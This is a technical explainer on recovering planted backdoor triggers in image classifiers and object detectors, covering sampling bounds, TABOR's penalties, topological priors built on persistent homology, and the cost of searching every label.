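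Some tasks, such as finding the poisoned images in a training set or looking for a sticker in camera footage, require the planted trigger or a close likeness. A flat orange patch that also causes the misclassification would be little help if the attacker had used a checkerboard.

Repairing a model can require more than one trigger. After Qiao and colleagues retrained their models on a single recovered trigger, the planted trigger's attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%. Retraining on the whole range of generated triggers left it between 1.2% and 5.9%. Retraining on the planted trigger left an average of 2.4%, but that figure measures only the planted trigger, so other patterns may still have worked.

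A recovered trigger does not always have to look much like the planted one to be useful for repair. In *Isolate Trigger*'s tests on handwritten digits, the recovered triggers caused errors on 99% of images, both for a small square and for a wave pattern that covered the whole image. The average pixel difference from the planted trigger was 0.005 for the square and 0.229 for the wave. After repair, the ASR was 0.10% for the planted square and 2.17% for the planted wave, only about two percentage points higher despite the much poorer match.

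### What blind sampling costs

Hwang and Seok work out how many tests are enough for an inspector who draws candidates at random and cannot see the weights. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a random candidate works. The inspector draws $L$ candidates, tests each on $r$ images, and accepts any whose measured ASR reaches the threshold. The chance of failure is at most

$$(1-\rho)^L + 2L\,e^{-2r\eta^2}.$$

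The first term is the chance that none of the $L$ candidates works. The second covers mistakes in measuring their success rates and depends on the margin $\eta$, the smallest gap between any candidate's true ASR and the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.8 and a margin of 0.1, every candidate must have an ASR of at least 0.9 or at most 0.7.

To keep the total chance of failure below $\delta$, the inspector can allow $\delta/2$ for each term, which gives

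$$L = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\rho}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} \right\rceil, \qquad r = \left\lceil \frac{1}{2\eta^2}\ln\frac{4L}{\delta} \right\rceil.$$

If one candidate in a million works, a search with a failure chance of 0.05 and a margin of 0.1 has to test about 3.7 million candidates on 976 images each, which takes about 3.6 billion predictions.

An inspector may not have 976 images. The most that NIST supplied in the second TrojAI test set was 20 clean images for each of 25 classes, which leaves 480 images outside the target class. The same guarantee would then require a margin of about 0.14. But the formula gives a sufficient number of tests, not the minimum. Most random patches probably flip almost no images, so an inspector who dropped each one after a few failures would need far fewer predictions.

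The result depends heavily on $\rho$, and one in a million is only an illustration. At that rate, about 800,000 of the $8\times10^{11}$ flat patches counted above would work. If only the planted patch worked, the formula would give about $3\times10^{12}$ draws, more than it would take to try every patch once. A good prior raises $\rho$ by excluding candidates that don't work, but a prior that excludes the working ones can reduce it to zero. Attackers can also lower $\rho$. Hwang and Seok cite an attack called BELT, which keeps the planted trigger effective while making the model less responsive to variations on it.

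### Why success rates do not fix the number of queries

An inspector without access to the weights can do better than blind sampling by using each result to choose the next candidate. *DeBackdoor* (2025) does this with simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes to a candidate, keeps those that help, and occasionally accepts one that hurts to avoid getting stuck. In tests on eight attacks, five architectures and five datasets, it outperformed detectors that had fewer restrictions on what they could use.

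Hwang and Seok show that the number of queries such a search needs can vary greatly even when the triggers work equally well. They imagine an inspector who has a list of possible trojaned models and knows how each would respond to every trigger. The inspector gets one model from the list, without knowing which, and has to find a trigger that works on it in as few queries as possible. In each query, the inspector pastes a trigger onto an image and sees the label the model predicts.

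They constructed two such lists, called FAST and SLOW. Every trigger has the same success rate on the corresponding models in both lists. Any single query also returns each label equally often across the two lists. Yet the number of queries needed in the worst case differs:

| Models on the list | FAST | SLOW | Either list, if the inspector sees only whether the target label appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
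| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

The difference comes from the wrong labels that unsuccessful triggers produce. In FAST, each answer can rule out about half the remaining models. In SLOW, an answer may rule out only one model from a large group. The number of queries therefore grows with the logarithm of the list's length in FAST and in proportion to the length in SLOW. If the inspector ignores the wrong labels and records only whether the target appeared, the advantage of FAST disappears.

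Hwang and Seok trained 168 image classifiers to behave like the models on these lists, and all 6,048 responses they checked matched the design. This confirms that real networks can behave this way, but the researchers trained these ones to give particular wrong labels. A real inspector also has no complete list of possible models. The result rules out any general formula that predicts the number of queries from success rates alone, but it doesn't show how many a typical trojaned model would need.

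An inspector who has the weights can follow the gradient, so these limits do not apply. The inspector learns much less from a query, because a small change to the image usually doesn't change the predicted label. An attacker can still make the gradients less useful. Hwang and Seok describe an attack called GRASP that shrinks the region around the planted trigger in which similar patterns work. This makes gradient-based inversion harder without substantially weakening the backdoor.

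## Restricting the trigger's size, smoothness and position

Many patterns besides the planted trigger can flip a model's predictions, so researchers use priors to narrow the search. *TOP* (Huster and Ekwedike, 2021) describes the ideal set of candidates as the smallest one that still contains the changes the trigger makes. Any prior could rule out the trigger the attacker chose.

Most of these priors are penalties, which raise the loss for some masks, but the search can still choose those masks if they flip the classifier's prediction on enough images. A few are hard constraints, which forbid some masks.

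### Size

The simplest prior is Neural Cleanse's size penalty, $\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$. It would exclude a real trigger that covers the whole image, such as a colour filter. Huster and Ekwedike note that filters change an image greatly by any measure of size.

The penalty can also make the search recover only a fragment of a large patch. In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) planted a black square of 100 by 100 pixels in the top left corner of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. The mask that Neural Cleanse recovered lay entirely inside the square but covered only 3.8% of it.

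Mask size can mislead if the inspector compares labels too early in the search. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI model in which the true target label still had a very large trigger after the first round of optimisation, and many other labels had smaller ones until round five. The K-Arm scanner therefore selects the next label to optimise based partly on how fast each label's trigger is shrinking.

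### TABOR's four penalties

Guo and colleagues trained one clean and one trojaned traffic-sign classifier and ran the search on both without penalties to see what false triggers look like. Some false triggers were very large or scattered across the image. Others were compact but covered the sign. For the true target label, the search found a pattern that covered the planted trigger but extended beyond it. TABOR adds a penalty for each of these problems.

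**Oversized triggers.** The size penalty applies to both the mask and the part of the pattern outside it:

$$R_1=\lambda_1E(m)+\lambda_2E(\theta'),\qquad \theta'=(1-m)\odot\theta.$$

Here $E$ is the elastic net, which adds the L1 norm to the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). Like the L1 norm alone, it penalizes filters and other large triggers. But the L2 norm doesn't help against faint smears. A mask of 16 solid pixels has an elastic net of $16+4=20$, while 64 pixels at a value of 0.25 have $16+2=18$, so the smear gets the lower penalty.

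**Scattered triggers.** The next penalty compares each pixel with its neighbours:

$$R_2=\lambda_3s(m)+\lambda_4s(\theta'),$$

$$s(m)=\sum_{i,j}(m_{i,j}-m_{i,j+1})^2+\sum_{i,j}(m_{i,j}-m_{i+1,j})^2.$$

If the mask contains only 0s and 1s, $s(m)$ counts the pairs of neighboring pixels where one is masked and the other is not, which measures the length of the mask's boundary. Isolated dots have a lot of boundary for their area, so the penalty discourages them.

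The penalty also discourages watermarks made of thin lettering, which some attacks use as triggers. Guo and colleagues leave watermarks out of their study, arguing that attackers usually choose simple shapes to ensure a high success rate. Because $s(m)$ squares the differences, it also favours blurred edges. A sharp drop from 1 to 0 adds 1 to the penalty, while the same drop in four equal steps adds only 0.25. This makes the sharp outline of a sticker slightly harder to recover.

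**Triggers that block the object.** The third penalty blanks out the masked pixels and checks whether the model still recognises the image:

$$R_3=-\lambda_5\log f_y\big(x\odot(1-m)\big),$$

where $y$ is the image's correct label. A mask over the number on a speed-limit sign gets a high penalty, because the model can no longer read the sign. This is the only one of the four penalties that depends on where the trigger is. It reflects Guo and colleagues' assumption that attackers put triggers in a corner, where they don't hide anything important. If an attacker did put a sticker over the number, the penalty would work against finding it.

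Black triggers may also be a problem, because blanking a pixel sets it to zero, which is black in ordinary colour values. If the planted trigger is a black square, blanking the correct pixels would put the trigger into the image instead of removing it, and the correct mask would get a high penalty.

**Triggers with unnecessary pixels.** The last penalty shows the model the trigger alone on a blank background:

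$$R_4=-\lambda_6\log f_t(m\odot\theta).$$

The penalty is low if the trigger by itself produces the target label $t$. Guo and colleagues took the idea from methods that explain a prediction by finding the few pixels responsible for it. Together with the size penalty, this penalty favours a mask with exactly the pixels that matter. However, it would wrongly exclude a one-to-one trigger. For example, a polygon that makes the classifier misclassify only stop signs as speed limits may do nothing on a blank background, because there is no stop sign.

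### Does TABOR reduce false alarms?

Guo and colleagues compared TABOR with Neural Cleanse on traffic signs and on 50 ImageNet classes. They planted 20 triggers for each dataset. Each trigger was a square or a Firefox logo in a corner, from 6 by 6 to 100 by 100 pixels. The table shows their results averaged over the 20 triggers.

| | Neural Cleanse | TABOR |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs: share of recovered mask inside the planted trigger | 0.60 | 0.92 |
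| Traffic signs: share of planted trigger recovered | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet: share of recovered mask inside the planted trigger | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet: share of planted trigger recovered | 0.04 | 0.33 |

TABOR's masks contain far fewer stray pixels, but they still miss much of the trigger. On ImageNet, TABOR recovered 53% of the area of square triggers but only 13% of the area of logo triggers. The priors suit a square better than a logo, and the logo's more complicated colours may also have made it harder to recover.

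There is less evidence on false alarms. Guo and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged a clean model and that TABOR did not, but they list only one clean model per dataset. In trojaned models, TABOR typically flagged the true target along with some labels that were not the attacker's target. To judge a recovered trigger, Neural Cleanse checks for an unusually small mask, while TABOR uses a score that combines the mask's size and smoothness with three measures of how the model responds to the trigger. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the penalties from that of the score.

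*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) later tested TABOR and Neural Cleanse on many more clean models, after adapting both methods to object detectors, which locate and label several objects in one picture. TABOR wrongly flagged 9.6% of the clean models, compared with 19.9% for Neural Cleanse, but it also caught slightly fewer of the trojaned models, 31.8% against 34.9%. This supports the claim that TABOR reduces false alarms, though neither method was very useful as a detector in this setting. TABOR also did little better than guessing in two of the four TrojAI rounds on which Hu and colleagues used it as a baseline.

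### Spread

Hu and colleagues use a shorter formula that combines the mask's size with how far it extends:

$$R(m)=\bar m+\sigma_X+\sigma_Y.$$

The first term, $\bar m$, is the average mask value, which is the L1 norm divided by the number of pixels. Rescaling the mask's values to add up to 1 gives a probability distribution over the image, and the other two terms, $\sigma_X$ and $\sigma_Y$, are its standard deviations in the horizontal and vertical directions.

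The penalty measures distances from the mask's own centre, so a patch in the middle of a sign has the same $R(m)$ as an identical patch in a corner. Making the whole mask fainter doesn't reduce the spread, because the rescaling cancels out the change.

For small patches, the spread adds much more to the penalty than the size does. A 4-by-4 square in a 224-by-224 image has an average mask value of about 0.0003. Its two standard deviations add up to about 0.01, or some 30 times as much, if distances are fractions of the image's width. The formula therefore mainly penalises masks whose parts are far apart. It would wrongly penalise a trigger made of two small stickers at opposite corners of a sign, because their spread is large even though they cover few pixels.

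### Four masks of the same size

The penalties differ across four example masks, each with 16 solid pixels and away from the image's border. In one mask, the pixels are isolated and form a four-by-four grid with one-pixel gaps. Another has two blocks, each two pixels high and four wide, side by side with a one-pixel gap. The spread is $\sigma_X+\sigma_Y$, measured in pixels.

| Mask | L1 norm | Boundary length | Spread | Number of pieces |
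|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4 square | 16 | 16 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 16 isolated pixels | 16 | 64 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1-by-16 bar | 16 | 34 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Two 2-by-4 blocks | 16 | 24 | 3.2 | 2 |

The L1 penalty is the same for all four masks. The smoothness penalty, which tracks boundary length, is highest for the isolated pixels, but it is lower for the two blocks than for the bar. Counting pieces ranks the bar ahead of the blocks, because the bar is one piece and the blocks are two. If the attacker used a single strip of tape, the bar is the better guess, and a smoothness penalty pushes the search away from it.

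The bar also has a higher spread penalty than the two blocks, and a slightly higher one than the isolated pixels. But if the gap between the blocks is four pixels or more, their spread exceeds the bar's. Their boundary length stays at 24 however far apart they are, so the smoothness penalty doesn't change with the gap.

None of these penalties directly favours a trigger in one piece. Hu and colleagues found that the recovered triggers could still be scattered and unrealistic even with $R(m)$ in the loss, so they added a penalty on the number of pieces. This requires a way to count pieces in a mask whose values lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The penalty doesn't restrict the shape of each piece, so a long squiggle counts the same as a square.

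### Allowing only polygons

Cheng and colleagues impose a hard constraint on shape in ODSCAN, their scanner for object detectors. Attackers can train these models to respond only to a precise trigger, so a rough approximation may not work. ODSCAN confines the trigger to a small square region and multiplies its mask by a second mask, a polygon bounded by four adjustable lines. The polygon's edges are slightly soft, so gradient descent can move them. In a test on 12 trojaned and 12 clean models, ODSCAN caught 11 of the trojaned models with the polygon mask and 6 without it. Because of the constraint, the search cannot find filters, overlays or any patch larger than the region. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* that ODSCAN also fails when one trigger disrupts every object in a scene. They attribute this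 to its assumptions that a trigger acts locally and turns one class into another.

### Signs of a badly set weight

If a penalty's weight $\lambda$ is too low, the mask spreads over the image, and if it is too high, the search finds no trigger that flips the label. A rough calculation shows how high is too high. Suppose the planted trigger covers 16 pixels and raises the probability of the target label from 0.02 to 0.9, which lowers the classification loss from about 3.9 to 0.1. With only an L1 penalty, the penalty on the trigger is $16\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above $3.8/16$, or about 0.24, an empty mask has a lower total loss than the planted trigger, so the optimization favors the empty mask.

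At the other extreme, a mask over the whole image could remove at most the remaining 0.1 of loss. In a 224-by-224 image, this would require about 50,000 extra pixels, which is worthwhile only if $\lambda$ is below about two millionths. The range of usable weights in between is wide, although gradient descent can still get stuck when the weight is in that range.

A weight that is too high for one shape may be fine for another. With a smoothness penalty alone, the search can find the 4-by-4 square at weights up to about 0.24, but the 1-by-16 bar only up to $3.8/34$, or about 0.11. At a weight of 0.15, the search could find square triggers but would reject equally effective bars. An inspector who tuned the weight on models with square triggers would not notice that the search was rejecting bars.

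TABOR adjusts its six weights during the search much as Neural Cleanse adjusts its single weight, raising or lowering them all by the same factor. This corrects their overall strength but not the balance between them. The starting values also depend on the data. Guo and colleagues' starting weight on the mask's size was a thousand times larger for ImageNet than for traffic signs.

Guo and colleagues tested how much the weights' starting values matter on one traffic-sign model. They tried every combination of two starting values per weight, one a hundred times the other, and the detection results hardly changed. But the planted trigger was an 8-by-8 square in a corner, which suits all of TABOR's penalties, so the test is weak evidence about triggers with more awkward shapes.

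When no trigger flips the label, the inspector can lower the weights one at a time to find which one is responsible. A constraint that is too loose may also cause the failure. Cheng and colleagues varied the width of ODSCAN's square region on 24 models, half of them trojaned. With a region 6% as wide as the image, ODSCAN detected 11 of the 12 trojans. At 25%, it detected 3. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of finding a precise trigger in a larger region.

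## Restricting the number of separate pieces: the topological prior

Hu and colleagues limit the number of separate pieces with a topological loss, which pushes the mask towards a single connected component. Topology is the study of properties that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of separate pieces. Gradient descent can't minimise this number directly, because it is always whole and gradient descent needs a quantity that changes gradually.

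### Why the search cannot simply count pieces

Take a single row of seven mask pixels:

$$0.1,\ 0.9,\ 0.3,\ 0.7,\ 0.2,\ 0.5,\ 0.1.$$

To count the pieces, an inspector has to choose a threshold and keep only the pixels at or above it, so the count depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | Pixels kept | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 and 0.7 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 | 3 |
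| 0.25 | 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7 together; 0.5 alone | 2 |
| 0.15 | the middle five | 1 |

Even with a fixed threshold, gradient descent can't minimize the number of pieces directly. At a threshold of 0.4 the row has three pieces, and raising the 0.3 pixel to 0.31 still leaves three. The slope of the count is zero, so it doesn't show gradient descent which way to change the pixel. The count stays at three until that pixel reaches 0.4, then drops to two. *Hodge Spectral Surrogates for Topology-Constrained Optimization* (Kanno and Shimada, 2026) describes the same obstacle in networks of linked points, where a small change in the links can abruptly change the count.

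The number of pieces also doesn't show how close a gap is to closing. *Topology-Preserving Deep Image Segmentation* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper with the same first author as the trigger work, compares two soft images that break in the same place when thresholded at 0.5. Both have the same number of pieces, but the gap is shallow in one and deep in the other, and the shallow gap takes a much smaller change to close.

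### Lowering the water level

Persistent homology avoids the choice of threshold by tracking the pieces across all thresholds. The mask can be seen as a landscape in which each pixel's value is its height and the threshold is the water level. As the water falls from above the highest peak, an island appears at each peak, and the islands grow and eventually meet.

Each island is a piece. Its birth is the water level at which it appears, which is the height of its peak. When two islands meet, the one with the lower peak dies, and the other continues as the combined island. A piece's persistence is the difference between its birth and its death. Mountaineers call the same measure prominence and use it to decide whether a summit counts as a separate mountain.

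In the example row, the first piece appears at 0.9, the second at 0.7 and the third at 0.5. When the level falls to 0.3, the dip between the two highest peaks joins their pieces, and the piece with the 0.7 peak dies. At 0.2, the next dip joins the piece with the 0.5 peak to the others, so that piece dies too.

| Peak | Birth | Death | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | never | |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
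| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

In a full two-dimensional mask, islands can meet along many routes. An island dies at the highest pass that connects it to one with a higher peak.

A persistence diagram plots each piece as a dot, with its birth on one axis and its death on the other. Solid, well-separated pieces lie far from the diagonal, where birth equals death, and faint ripples lie close to it. A theorem in *Persistence-based topological optimization*, a survey by Carrière, Ike and colleagues (2026), guarantees that the diagram changes gradually with the mask. If no mask value changes by more than 0.01, no birth or death has to move by more than 0.01, although pieces with a persistence of up to 0.02 may appear or vanish.

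### The loss and one step of gradient descent

Hu and colleagues square the persistence of every piece except the most persistent one, $p^*$, and add the results:

$$L_{\text{topo}}(m)=\sum_{p\neq p^*}\big(\text{birth}(p)-\text{death}(p)\big)^2.$$

For the example row the loss is $0.4^2+0.3^2=0.25$. A mask with a single peak has a loss of zero.

Each birth and each death is the value of one pixel, so the loss has a slope with respect to those pixels. For the piece with the 0.7 peak, the slope is $2\times0.4=+0.8$ at the peak and −0.8 at the dip where the piece dies. For the piece with the 0.5 peak, the slopes are +0.6 and −0.6. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it lowers the extra peaks and raises the dips. The table shows one step of size 0.1.

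| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | +0.8 | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
| After | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.1 |

The two persistences fall to 0.24 and 0.18, and the loss falls to 0.09. Each further step of this size removes 40% of what remains of each persistence. If no other loss acted on the mask, the row would approach 0.1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.35, 0.35, 0.1, which has one peak and two flat stretches.

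### Origins in image segmentation

Researchers first used losses like this one for segmentation, the task of marking which pixels of an image belong to an object. A network can label nearly every pixel correctly and still make a serious mistake. For example, in a microscope image of brain tissue, leaving a tiny gap in the membrane between two neurons merges them into one. The segmentation loss of Hu and colleagues compares the persistence diagram of the network's output with that of a correct, hand-drawn segmentation. It matches dots between the two diagrams and penalises the distance between matched dots. It treats unmatched dots as noise and pushes them to the diagonal.

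An inspector has no correct mask to compare with. A closer precedent is Clough, Byrne and colleagues (2019), in *A Topological Loss Function for Deep-Learning based Image Segmentation using Persistent Homology*, whose loss requires only the number of pieces and holes that the object should have. If the object should have one piece, the part of their loss that concerns pieces is

$$\big(1-\text{persistence}(p^*)^2\big)+\sum_{p\neq p^*}\text{persistence}(p)^2.$$

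The sum is the same as in the trigger search, but the extra term strengthens the main piece until its persistence reaches 1. Clough and colleagues treat the main piece as dying at zero, so the example row would have a loss of $0.19+0.25=0.44$, and an empty mask would have a loss of 1. In the trigger search, an empty mask has a topological loss of zero, so only the need to flip the prediction keeps the mask from disappearing.

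Good evidence suggests that such losses correct topology in segmentation. Clough and colleagues trained a network to outline the heart's left ventricle, using 20 labelled scans and 400 unlabelled ones. With the topological loss, 80.5% of the outlines had the right number of pieces and holes, compared with 59.8% for a network trained on the labelled scans alone and 68.1% for one that also learned from its own predictions on the unlabelled scans. But these networks had already learned roughly where the heart was before the topological loss was applied, and a trigger search has no labelled examples from which to learn a similar starting point.

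Another approach applies persistent homology to the model's neurons instead of the trigger. In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) link neurons whose activity rises and falls together, then look for persistent loops in the resulting network. In trojaned models they found loops that connect neurons near the input with neurons near the output, which they interpret as shortcuts. These loops are evidence about the model as a whole, and computing them would be too slow for a penalty within a trigger search. *UNICORN* (2023), a paper on a general method for trigger inversion, reports that extracting these features takes 373 seconds for one mid-sized network, so doing it at each of thirty search steps would take about three hours.

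### Erasing a piece or joining it to the main one

The topological loss can remove an extra piece by lowering its peak or by filling the gap beside it. Both of these rows have a loss of zero:

$$\text{erased:}\quad 0.1,\ 0.9,\ 0.3,\ 0.3,\ 0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0.1$$

$$\text{joined:}\quad 0.1,\ 0.9,\ 0.7,\ 0.7,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.1$$

The other losses help determine which outcome the search reaches. If the pixel at 0.7 helps to flip the model's prediction, the label-flipping loss keeps it high, and the dip has to rise to its level. If the pixel doesn't help, nothing opposes the downward push and the peak sinks.

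The width of the gap also matters, though it does not appear in the formula. Suppose the row is 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8. Each step raises only one of the three gap pixels but always lowers the same peak. After one step of size 0.1, the peak is at 0.66 and one gap pixel is at 0.24. The other two are still at 0.1, so the persistence is 0.56. With a gap of one pixel, it would be 0.42. The value of a lone pixel far from the main piece therefore tends to fall away before the gap fills.

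By contrast, a broad, solid patch wears down slowly, because lowering one of its 25 pixels leaves the other 24 just as high. Meanwhile, a narrow gap beside it fills. The loss therefore tends to erase isolated specks and join larger parts that are close together, which suits a search for stickers.

The loss can also protect the wrong piece. It exempts whichever piece has the highest peak, so it would spare a single stray pixel at 0.95 and penalize a solid 5-by-5 patch at 0.9. Clough and colleagues warn of a similar problem in segmentation, where their loss doesn't indicate which piece to keep if the output has several large ones and should have one. They found such failures rare. In a trigger search, the label-flipping loss may help identify the right piece if one piece causes most of the flipping.

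Hu and colleagues give the topological loss a weight of 10, which heavily penalizes a second piece. Their label-flipping loss is the probability that the model still assigns to the image's correct label, so it can't exceed 1. An extra piece with a persistence of 0.4 adds $10\times0.16=1.6$ to the total loss. At any persistence above about 0.32, an extra piece increases the total loss by more than flipping the prediction could reduce it. The penalty therefore nearly rules out a second solid piece in the first search on an image, when the diversity loss has no other candidates to compare. The search may still return one if it stops before reaching the minimum.

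### How the computer pairs peaks with dips

Finding the births and deaths requires a list of which pixels touch. Hu and colleagues divide the mask into pixels, links between neighbouring pixels, and the squares that four links enclose. A 224-by-224 mask has 50,176 pixels, 99,904 links and 49,729 squares. The squares matter only for holes, so the pixels and links are enough to track the separate pieces.

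A link surfaces when the lower of its two pixels does. The computer goes through the links in the order they surface, and each link claims whichever of its two pixels surfaced later. If an earlier link has already claimed that pixel, the computer adds the two links together, and the pixel they share cancels out. In the example row this works as follows:

- The link between the 0.9 and 0.3 pixels surfaces at 0.3 and claims the 0.3 pixel. That pixel is born and dies at the same level, so it has no persistence.
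- The link between the 0.3 and 0.7 pixels also surfaces at 0.3. The 0.3 pixel already has a claim on it, so the computer adds the two links, which leaves the 0.9 and 0.7 pixels. The 0.7 pixel surfaced later, so its piece dies at 0.3.
- The link between the 0.7 and 0.2 pixels surfaces at 0.2 and claims the 0.2 pixel.
- The link between the 0.2 and 0.5 pixels surfaces at 0.2 as well. Adding the previous link leaves the 0.7 and 0.5 pixels, so the piece with the 0.5 peak dies at 0.2.

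No link is paired with the 0.9 pixel, which belongs to the main piece. The computer stores the links as columns of a large matrix, and adding and cancelling them is a form of matrix reduction.

The definition of a link affects what counts as one piece. If links run only along rows and columns, two pixels that touch at a corner are separate, and a diagonal line one pixel wide has as many pieces as pixels. Clough and colleagues treat each pixel as a filled square instead, so pixels that share a corner are connected.

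The calculation adds time to every step of the search. Carrière and colleagues give a worst-case running time that grows with the cube of the number of elements, but for images Clough and colleagues give one proportional to the number of pixels. They needed about 10 seconds for 100 images of 80 by 80 pixels. At that rate, a 224-by-224 mask would take about 0.8 seconds per step. Clough and colleagues suggest shrinking the image to save time.

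### Why only a few pixels receive a push

Each extra piece sends a gradient to at most two pixels, its peak and the pixel where it dies. A 224-by-224 mask with 20 extra pieces therefore receives a topological gradient at no more than 40 of its 50,176 pixels. Carrière and colleagues describe the consequence as "sparse gradients and slow, erratic convergence". The basic method eventually converges under mild conditions, but the theory does not predict how quickly it will converge or how good the result will be. *Towards Scalable Persistence-Based Topological Optimization* (2026) describes the same weakness for sets of points, where most points do not move in a given step.

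The problem is probably less serious at the start of a trigger search. If the mask begins as random noise, about one pixel in five is higher than its four neighbours, so there are around 10,000 pieces and the topological gradient acts on many thousands of pixels. It becomes sparse only once most of the pieces have disappeared. The label-flipping loss and the size and spread penalty, $R(m)$, also act on pixels across the whole mask throughout the search.

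The pushes can also move abruptly. Suppose a mask has peaks of 0.90 and 0.89 with a dip of 0.3 between them. The topological loss lowers the 0.89 peak and leaves the 0.90 peak alone. If the label-flipping loss then raises the 0.89 peak to 0.91, the downward push jumps to the 0.90 peak, which may be on the far side of the image. The topological loss hardly changes, going from 0.348 to 0.36. Kanno and Shimada identify such switches as a general weakness of losses based on persistence.

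Carrière and colleagues describe two remedies. One combines the gradients of slightly different versions of the data. The other moves all the elements in the way at once, which could fill a three-pixel gap in a single step. Kanno and Shimada instead replace the pairing with a matrix built from the links, called a Laplacian. Eigenvalues are numbers that summarise a matrix, and the Laplacian has one eigenvalue of zero for each separate piece. These eigenvalues change smoothly as links strengthen or weaken, and Kanno and Shimada's loss acts on those at or near zero. It spread the gradient more widely in tests on sets of points, but they did not test it on trigger masks.

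### What the loss does not measure

The topological loss restricts only the number of pieces. For the four 16-pixel masks compared in the previous section, it has the following values when every masked pixel is 1 and the rest are 0.

| Mask | Topological loss |
|---|---|
| 4-by-4 square | 0 |
| 1-by-16 bar | 0 |
| Two 2-by-4 blocks | 1 |
| 16 isolated pixels | 15 |

The two blocks would still have a loss of 1 if they were ten times as large or at opposite corners of the image. A mask that covers the whole image has a loss of 0. Clough and colleagues found that correct topology does not guarantee a sensible shape. They reconstructed one blurred handwritten 3 under three assumptions about its pieces and holes. Each reconstruction had the topology they asked for, but not all looked like real digits. Hu and colleagues therefore keep $R(m)$ in the total loss to limit the mask's size and spread.

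Persistent homology can also track holes, which appear when a ring of pixels closes and disappear when its centre fills in. Hu and colleagues leave holes out of their loss, so a ring and a solid disc score the same. This seems sensible because an attacker could use a ring-shaped sticker or a letter O as a trigger.

The loss also does not depend on where a piece is. This is a drawback in segmentation, because the object has a correct position. *Persistent Homology with Improved Locality Information for more Effective Delineation* (2021) argues that persistence diagrams discard too much location information, so a network trained with them can still get the topology wrong. Ignoring location is an advantage in a trigger search, since the inspector does not know where the attacker put the trigger.

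### Fewer iterations

The topological loss cut the search from about 50 iterations to about 30, which Hu and colleagues attribute to a smaller search space. The search also found a better trigger, and they think the effect deserves further investigation.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a penalty does not remove any masks from the search. The size of the gradients may matter more. With a weight of 10, the topological loss pushes down the peak of a speck with a persistence of 0.1 with a gradient of 2. The part of $R(m)$ that penalises the average mask value has a gradient of only 1/50,176, or about 0.00002, at each pixel of a 224-by-224 mask. The topological loss could therefore clear away specks that the size penalty would take far longer to remove. The difference would be smaller with an optimiser that rescales each pixel's steps.

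The comparison favours the full method, because Hu and colleagues chose the weights of the topological and diversity losses to make the search converge as fast as possible. Each iteration with the topological loss also takes longer, since the computer has to find all the births and deaths, so a 40% cut in iterations may save much less than 40% of the time.

### When one piece is the wrong assumption

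For patch triggers, there is some evidence that the patterns recovered from trojaned models are more compact than those from clean models. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) recovered triggers from encoders, which are networks that turn images into lists of features for other models to use. The attacker's trigger was a white square in the lower right corner. Patterns from the trojaned encoders used far fewer pixels than those from clean ones and clustered towards that corner, while patterns from the clean encoders were scattered across the image.

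But if scatter is a sign that a model is clean, penalizing scatter could hide that sign. Hu and colleagues apply the topological loss to every model they inspect, so it also makes false triggers from clean models more compact. The loss helps detection only if clean models are harder to fool with a single compact patch than trojaned models are. In that case, a search on a clean model should flip the prediction less successfully or leave extra pieces in the recovered trigger. They give both the flip success rate and the number of pieces to their trojan-detection network.

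The prior is wrong for a trigger made of several parts, such as two small stickers at opposite corners of a sign. If the prior has a weight of 10, the second sticker adds about 10 to the total loss, which strongly pushes the search toward dropping it. The recovered trigger may still be useful if one sticker is enough to activate the backdoor, but it will fail if the model responds only to both together.

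The search could instead connect the stickers with a strip of mask pixels. A strip of 200 pixels would add only 0.004 to the average mask value. It could also be invisible, because Hu and colleagues search on one image at a time, so the pattern could copy that image's colours along the strip. Gradient descent may never find this solution, though, because the topological loss fills a gap only a pixel or so at a time while lowering the second sticker's peak.

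The fourth TrojAI test set includes models with more than one trigger, where each trigger changes one source class to one target label. The topological prior is compatible with these models as long as each trigger is in one piece.

Changes to the whole image also violate the assumption behind the prior, although the topological loss does not penalise them. The loss does not help find colour filters either, and $R(m)$ pushes the search towards small patches, so Hu and colleagues search for filters separately. *InverTune* (2025), a defence for models that match images with text, uses a mask and a pattern to search for patches, triggers scattered over the image and whole-image changes. Adding a penalty on separate pieces to that search would make the scattered triggers harder to find.

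## Running several different searches when the target label is unknown

The inspector can't infer the attacker's target label from priors on the trigger's shape. They can search for a trigger for each label in turn, use a scheduler that concentrates on the most promising labels, or leave the label out of the loss and push each image out of its own class. Hu and colleagues take the last approach, which needs the fewest searches but may end at the wrong label. They therefore run the search several times and add a diversity loss that pushes each new trigger candidate away from those already found.

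### Searching for every label

Trying every label is the most common approach, and both Neural Cleanse and *UNICORN* use it. With 1,000 classes and three candidates for each, it takes 3,000 searches. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) timed Neural Cleanse on models with 1,000 ImageNet classes. Finding one candidate for each label took about 61 hours per model, so finding three per label would take more than a week.

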